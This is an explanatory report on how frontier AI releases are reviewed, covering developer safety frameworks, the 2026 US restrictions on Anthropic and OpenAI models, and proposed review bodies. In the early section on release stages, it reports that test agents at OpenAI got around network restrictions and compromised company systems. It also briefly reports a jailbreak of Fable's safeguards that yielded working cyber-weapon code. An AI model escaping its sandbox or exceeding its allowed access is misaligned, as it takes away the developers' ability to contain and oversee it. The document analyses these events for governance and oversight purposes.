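# Independent and polycentric review of AI model releases: membership, evidence, appeal and accountability

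## How AI models are released and withdrawn, and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The company that builds a model usually decides who may use it, how soon and with what restrictions, and whether to withdraw it later. Governments have begun to influence these decisions, as have outside evaluators, who are people or organisations that test a model or a developer's safety practices and report what they find. A review body, which is an institution outside the developer, would go further than an evaluator by judging whether a model may be released to users and whether it must be withdrawn. Few decisions about frontier models pass through an independent review body with published rules and a right of appeal.

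*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the capabilities spread quickly. The speed of that spread determines how much a reviewer can still undo after a model is released.

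### The stages of release

Release, or deployment, means making a model available for use, and it usually happens in steps. The first users are the developer's own staff and the AI agents they use, so harm can start before any customer has access to the model. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until after an audit in July.

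Selected partners get access next. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. Software security was the main concern. Earlier that year Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding flaws that hackers could exploit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

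At the third stage, anyone can use the model through a chatbot or an interface that lets other software call it, but the model stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for abuse, block a user or switch the model off. At the fourth stage, the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy.

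Recall means withdrawing or restricting a model after release. It is technically possible at the first three stages, though it cannot undo what users have already done with the model. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, in what the Brennan Center (2026) described as a chaotic ban, the company could still cut off access. Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a model that staff are still testing in-house can go straight to the fourth stage if an intruder copies it.

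### How a developer decides

Companies make these choices under policies they write themselves, commonly called frontier safety frameworks. The evaluation group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that have published one. The core of a framework is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before releasing it.

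A capability threshold describes a dangerous thing that a model might be able to do. For example, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry at a model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Staff test the model against the threshold, typically before launch and often during training and after launch as well. A low score is weak evidence that a model falls below the threshold if the testers did not try hard to draw out its abilities. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best.

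If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, tighter limits on who gets unfiltered access, and stronger security around the weights. If the safeguards fall short, the developer is supposed to withhold the model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and for halting development in eight.

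Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then make the final decision on the report and any release plans that follow from it, and inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust must both approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the risk anyway.

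The company can also change the rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and declined to commit itself to those recommendations.

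According to the change log that Anthropic (2026) keeps, the company finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its own three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but the same company set the deadline, missed it, judged the lapse harmless and then extended the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve of these documents for the organisation SaferAI, based on what they commit companies to do. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A criterion that a company never mentions scores 0%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases like "may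 consider".

| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% |

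The bottom row suggests that much of the governance gap is a matter of choice, since a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would reach 75%. The companies did comparatively well at describing how they make a go or no-go decision, but badly at giving anyone the job of objecting to it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. In another part of the assessment, all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. Recall got little attention. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

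These scores rate documents, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its document. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then launched Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that was scored. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came second on governance. The criteria are also deliberately demanding, as they come from industries with decades of practice.

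Some of the promises are now legally binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. As Stelling and colleagues point out, what counts as a violation remains unclear, and it is hard to show that a developer has broken a vague promise.

### Building, checking and stopping

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build a model, the ability to check it, and the authority to stop it. Debates about AI oversight tend to conflate the three.

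Suppose OpenAI has finished a model and wants to put it into ChatGPT. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff first send one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. A government office or a private evaluator may also test the model. OpenAI's leadership and board have the authority to stop the launch. Leadership can decide without the advisory group, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. A safety committee of the board can review decisions and demand information. An outside tester who finds something alarming can tell leadership and the board, and in some cases the public.

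In the United States, the government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. But CAISI runs the tests under agreements with the companies, and NIST describes the improvements it hopes for as "voluntary".

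An executive order of June 2026 added a federal review of up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Officials can still use other laws, as they did that month when they imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. In practice, the power to stop a model lay with officials outside CAISI, the office with the testing expertise. CAISI was only peripherally involved in the export control decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

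Evaluators elsewhere depend even more on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that, also in September, the heads of both companies committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. If they keep that promise, evaluators will see far more than they do now, but the companies could still withdraw the access.

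Under Anthropic's written terms, its external reviewers would receive the risk report with almost nothing redacted and could publish their criticisms if they protected confidential details. The company commits to this review only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for one. A reviewer may publicly conclude that the model is too dangerous, but the chief executive and the scaling officer are free to disagree.

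### Independence, contestability and accountability

Giving an outsider the power to stop a release would solve only part of the problem, because people would want to know whether they could trust the outsider. Three properties affect whether they could.

*Independence* is freedom from control by those under review or by interested officials. It depends on who appoints the reviewers, pays them, supplies their information and can remove them. *Contestability* is the practical ability of affected parties to learn the reasons for a decision, answer the evidence and have the decision changed. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that last condition, arguing that a written record of each decision and its maker makes a person answerable, but does not make anyone accountable if the record can change nothing.

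A body can be independent, accountable or open to challenge without being all three. Anthropic's external reviewers may not hold a financial interest in the company, which makes them fairly independent, even though Anthropic chooses them with the trust's approval. But the policy gives nobody a way to appeal against their report and sets no penalty if they get it badly wrong. OpenAI's leadership is accountable to the board, which can overrule it, but it is not independent, because it is judging its own product. A company could be open to challenge without being independent or accountable if it gave every customer it locked out of a model full reasons and a second hearing, but held that hearing before the same managers who made the first decision and who answer to no one for it.

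The officials who run federal review answer to the president and, less directly, to Congress and the courts. But the government finalised its testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A customer or rival who thinks a decision was wrong therefore has no published rule to check it against.

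CAISI is independent of the developers but not of the government. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If the reports are accurate, the country's main public tester cannot decide for itself whether to publish what it finds.

### The case for outside review, and the case against

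The main argument for outside review is that developers judge their own products while racing one another. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, writing that if one company pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It says the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic has an interest in seeing its rivals bound by the same rules, but it is still notable that a developer thinks someone else should make the final decision.

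The companies' frameworks support this argument. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all measured some risks relative to what competitors or existing tools already offer, so when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others drops too. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, concluded in 2023 that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. OpenAI's runaway test agents are weaker evidence, because they show that internal checks can miss something serious for two months but not whether an outsider would have caught it sooner.

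The most immediate objection is delay. OpenAI accepted the staged launch of GPT-5.6 but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", and RANE warned that federal limits could slow American innovation and shift sales to Chinese rivals. RANE's warning is a forecast, and the executive order's 30-day ceiling puts some limit on the delay, but a month matters more when a competitor outside the scheme can launch in the meantime.

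The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about political control. It argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and may move from safety demands to demands about what a model is allowed to say. This seems the most serious of the objections, and the unpublished federal framework does nothing to weaken it. But the objection is to a veto held by the executive branch. It applies much less to reviewers whom officials cannot remove and who must follow published rules, so it matters at least as much to how a review body is designed as to whether there should be one.

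Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic observes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of review it wants. It asks for reviewers who know how safety tests can mislead and whose income does not depend entirely on AI companies, and presumably few people meet both requirements. Transformer says CAISI has the right expertise but too little money, authority and influence. Hiring would help, though slowly, and a review body that opened before it had enough staff could end up approving models based on the developer's own tests.

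## The US government's 2026 reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI models

In the summer of 2026 the US government twice kept a new frontier model from most of its potential users. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its model, and it asked OpenAI to release its model only to a short list of customers. At the time, officials were still writing the rules for a voluntary review. They finished the rules in August and did not publish them.

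### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June (full text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

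The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days came before release to those partners, so the public might wait much longer. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

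The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and two clauses near its end matter just as much. One preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the other denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. A company could therefore decline the review, and an agency could still restrict its model under another law. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used such a law to restrict a model from a company that had already been working with the government on testing.

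### The directive against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

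The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The American organisations using Mythos to defend their networks also lost access.

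Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

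The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited and doubts that they are broad enough to support the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone using Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

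Commerce would probably reply that a foreign laboratory could train a copy of a model on its answers to enough questions, which makes access nearly equivalent to release. This argument is weak, according to the essay, because the rules exempt compiled software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks it had a plausible case for controlling the weights and perhaps some dangerous outputs, but that a ban on all foreign access depended on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. A lawsuit filed on 23 June put the question before a federal court.

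Anthropic, the public and Congress each heard a different explanation. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of military-intelligence use and did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards.

The fullest public account came from David Sacks, who had already left as the White House's AI czar. According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein relays, a partner trusted by both sides (reportedly Amazon) showed that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the administration used the export control as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

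In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. This seems to conflict with Transformer's report that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that the law did not require them to.

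Anthropic later tried to reproduce the Amazon researchers' findings. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, switching off Fable took very little away from attackers. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The test does not address Sacks's other complaint, that Anthropic kept the product on sale after hearing about a flaw.

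Anthropic's bad relations with the administration made the directive harder to judge. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials would have done the same after a call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. Nobody has shown that the feud caused the directive, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials cared about capability. But because the administration had published no criteria, it could not easily prove that it was treating the companies alike.

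Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what facts the decision was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume.

### How Anthropic got its models back

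The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense if the aim was to help selected defenders.

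On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the stated reason, BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them. Fable became available again on 1 July, after nineteen days offline.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding work more often than before. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the recall is harder to explain, but only Anthropic has publicly reported CAISI's opinion.

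The company also made promises. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to hunt for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic's own account is more detailed:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
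- The company will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic says some of these changes continue work it was already doing. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce. The next developer to receive such a letter will therefore learn little from this case about how to get its restrictions lifted.

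Some informal control also remained after Commerce dropped the licence requirement for Mythos and Fable. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to its remaining American and foreign partners.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

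OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners, a figure that Quartz (2026) took from Bloomberg. Other customers had to wait, but they did not lose access to a model they were already using, as Anthropic's customers did.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the government had requested the restriction. The company said that the model did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework, and complained that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It accepted the restriction because it thought this was the surest way to release the model widely within weeks.

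CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quoted a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had said publicly that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

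The official was right about the law, since the government had made a request and used no legal power. But OpenAI may have been less free to refuse than that suggests, because BIS could impose a licence requirement at short notice. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the pathway in the executive order. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, and Axios's source said that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic directive.

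### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the order's deadline, but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. Companies had already sent back edits to a draft, but officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the companies were essentially relying on memory.

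Outsiders therefore know about the contents mostly from unnamed people who were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't define those capabilities or that risk. One of Axios's sources said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

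Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, preferably in a nearly finished state. During that time, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, in which case the review would cover the developer's internal use of the model, a stage that many governance proposals neglect. A mix of administration officials runs the review and no single agency is in charge, so a developer unhappy with the result might struggle to find out who made the decision.

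**Open-weight models.** The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly provides that nothing in it restricts them after release. There are two practical arguments for this exclusion. A lobbyist told Axios that a voluntary American process was never going to bring in Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A review also comes too late once a developer has published the weights, though that is the best argument for reviewing open models before release, when a warning can still change the outcome.

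The exemption spares American open-weight developers a hurdle, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the reviews to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

OpenAI's Astra was the first prominent candidate for review. In August OpenAI slowed the model's release because of its hacking ability and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing it. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's own account, says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

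That rating comes from OpenAI's framework, and the NSA's threshold is secret, so outsiders cannot tell from the rating whether Astra counts as a covered model or whether the testing was a review under the August rules. Six days after the launch, a White House official told Axios that the government's framework was still being implemented. Companies were still asking how to approach the government and who would examine their models, and it was still unclear what the framework covered when Conner wrote in mid-October.

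### Five questions for the government

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, published the day after the White House meeting, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. But she asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could find out how the review works. Based on the record described above, they could find out very little.

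| De Mooy's question | What an outsider could learn | Public answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The order's test concerns hacking ability. The threshold is secret. | No |
| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days of access under the order, with no rule on extensions or outcomes. | In part |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Developers and officials choose together. No criteria are public. | No |
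| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order offers no appeal and creates no enforceable rights. | No |
| What will the public be told, and when? | The order requires no public reports. | No |

The 30-day limit is the only fixed number, and it applied to neither of the summer's interventions. Lutnick's first letter applied "until further notice", and OpenAI's preview had no announced end date. De Mooy wants models to be released by default when the period expires, unless officials name a legal power to hold them longer and give their grounds in writing.

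De Mooy thinks the access list may matter most. She put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August. A bank or security firm on such a list can find and patch its weaknesses with a tool its competitors can't buy. A university left off the list has no published criteria to cite in challenging its exclusion.

If, as the White House maintains, the timing of a release rests entirely with the company, a developer that disagrees with the reviewers can launch anyway. That would be a better remedy than most appeals if not for the export controls Kessler mentions. De Mooy asks for a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, a defined way out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.

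### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reasons to want a fast procedure. If Sacks was right that a widely available model could help people build working cyber weapons, and that its maker had declined to act, ordinary rulemaking would have left the flaw open for months. Officials could also reverse a needless suspension within weeks, as they did, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid.

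This is a decent argument for an emergency order on 12 June. It is a weaker argument for what followed, because Commerce had eighteen days to present its evidence, in a classified session if necessary. The four House members had written that they would welcome such a session.

A reasonable defence of secrecy is that a published benchmark would show hostile governments what American agencies can detect and let developers train their models to score just under the threshold. Companies also need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets, as the order provides. De Mooy agrees that some technical detail should stay classified, but points out that export rules have for decades publicly specified the encryption key lengths that trigger controls, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The NSA could similarly name the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and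 keep the tests classified.

Security is a much weaker reason to keep the rest of the framework secret. An adversary would probably gain little from knowing when the 30 days start, how a hospital qualifies as a trusted partner or how many models the government reviewed last year. The secrecy may also discourage companies from submitting some of the models the government wants to see. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

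## Proposed forms: federal agency, industry-funded body, advisory evaluator or contract supervisor

Between June and September 2026, three leading developers proposed four institutions to review their models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, proposed a federal office that would test the most capable models but could not block their release. Eight days later, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block or reverse releases. On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the government. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees.

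The forms differ most in where the reviewer's authority comes from, which determines whether a developer can simply refuse.

| | Federal agency | Industry-funded body | Advisory evaluator | Contract supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Amodei, June | Hassabis, July | OpenAI, June | Amodei, September |
| Source of authority | Act of Congress | Developers' consent, later a legal requirement | Act of Congress | Agreement with the developer |
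| Funding | Public money, perhaps with an industry pool for outside testers | Mostly industry | Public money | Whatever the parties agree |
| Power to block | Yes | None at first, then a test that models must pass | No | No |
| Speed of creation | Slow, as it needs a law and staff | Months for the voluntary phase | Needs a law, but CAISI already exists | Weeks |
| Main way of failing | Political misuse or long delays | Capture by the companies that pay | Developers ignore the findings, or the deadline passes | The developer limits or ends access |

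### A federal agency that can block releases

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He would model regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs and can ground planes already in service. Anthropic had previously campaigned for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and report incidents. Amodei thinks anything stronger would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview changed that.

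Under the proposal, a qualified outside tester would assess any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The assessment would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government alone would then decide, in light of the results, whether to block the release. Private organisations could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them.

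Anthropic (2026) published a longer document with the essay, its *Advanced AI Framework*, which is noticeably more tentative. It gives lawmakers a menu of enforcement powers and suggests that they could start with the lighter ones. At the strong end, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. The agency could act on any of four grounds:

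- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards running.

Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could confine it to those four grounds, so that officials could not block a model based on their own opinion of its risk. They could also require it to sue for each remedy, with temporary orders allowed in an emergency, and to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

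Two days after the essay, the June directive against Fable and Mythos provided a test case. Had all these restraints been in force, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have needed a finding that the models were dangerous even with their safeguards on. If Anthropic was right that several other models could do what worried the government, he would also have had to explain why those models stayed on the market.

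Under these restraints, though, officials who can see a danger for themselves may be unable to act if the developer has hired a lenient evaluator. Anthropic anticipates this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random when the stakes are high. That would probably help, but it would also give the government back some of the discretion the restraints took away.

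An agency might also be slow. Later in the same essay, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he predicts that AI will overload them with new candidates. He worries less about delay in regulating AI, because he thinks its risks are the more urgent problem. But drug regulators are among the existing agencies most similar to the one he wants. Anthropic released several models in 2026, so even a one-year review would outlast the commercial life of many of the models it covered.

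### An industry-funded body on the model of FINRA

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. This gives FINRA something close to the power of a licensing agency.

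The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. Brokers pay for the system, but the SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from its disciplinary decisions. FINRA's board must also have more public governors than industry representatives.

Hassabis proposes a Standards Body for frontier AI. It would set the benchmark scores at which a model counts as "Frontier-class", design the safety tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the funding because the body would need to hire top researchers and buy a lot of computing power.

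The essay describes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis went further and envisaged a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's top prize.

Under the scheme, developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in the executive order. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The requirement could also apply to open-weight and foreign models, which the government's August framework leaves out.

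Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body operating before the end of 2026. That might be realistic for the voluntary phase, which needs little more than money, staff and the developers' agreement. The mandatory phase would need legal authority that no private body has by itself. FINRA can bar brokers from the industry because Congress made membership compulsory, and Congress would presumably have to do something similar here. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the board decided, the companies funding the body would have a strong interest in its decision.

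*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is the most useful critique of the analogy, partly because its three authors think a FINRA-style body could work. One was the NSA's chief AI officer and another was NIST's chief AI adviser. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that, before the 2008 financial crisis, paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant to prevent this kind of conflict, but the authors report concern that public governors can acquire conflicts of their own, so that a board comes to favour the industry while its formal composition stays the same.

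They see other differences from finance:

- A FINRA examination has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body would produce such findings regularly, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies.
- AI testing has no settled science. Models change after testing, and developers' scores reach the top of a benchmark and stop being informative.
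- Allied governments will hesitate to accept standards from an American body that American companies pay for.
- Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. A body with an independent board could still see only what the companies chose to show it.

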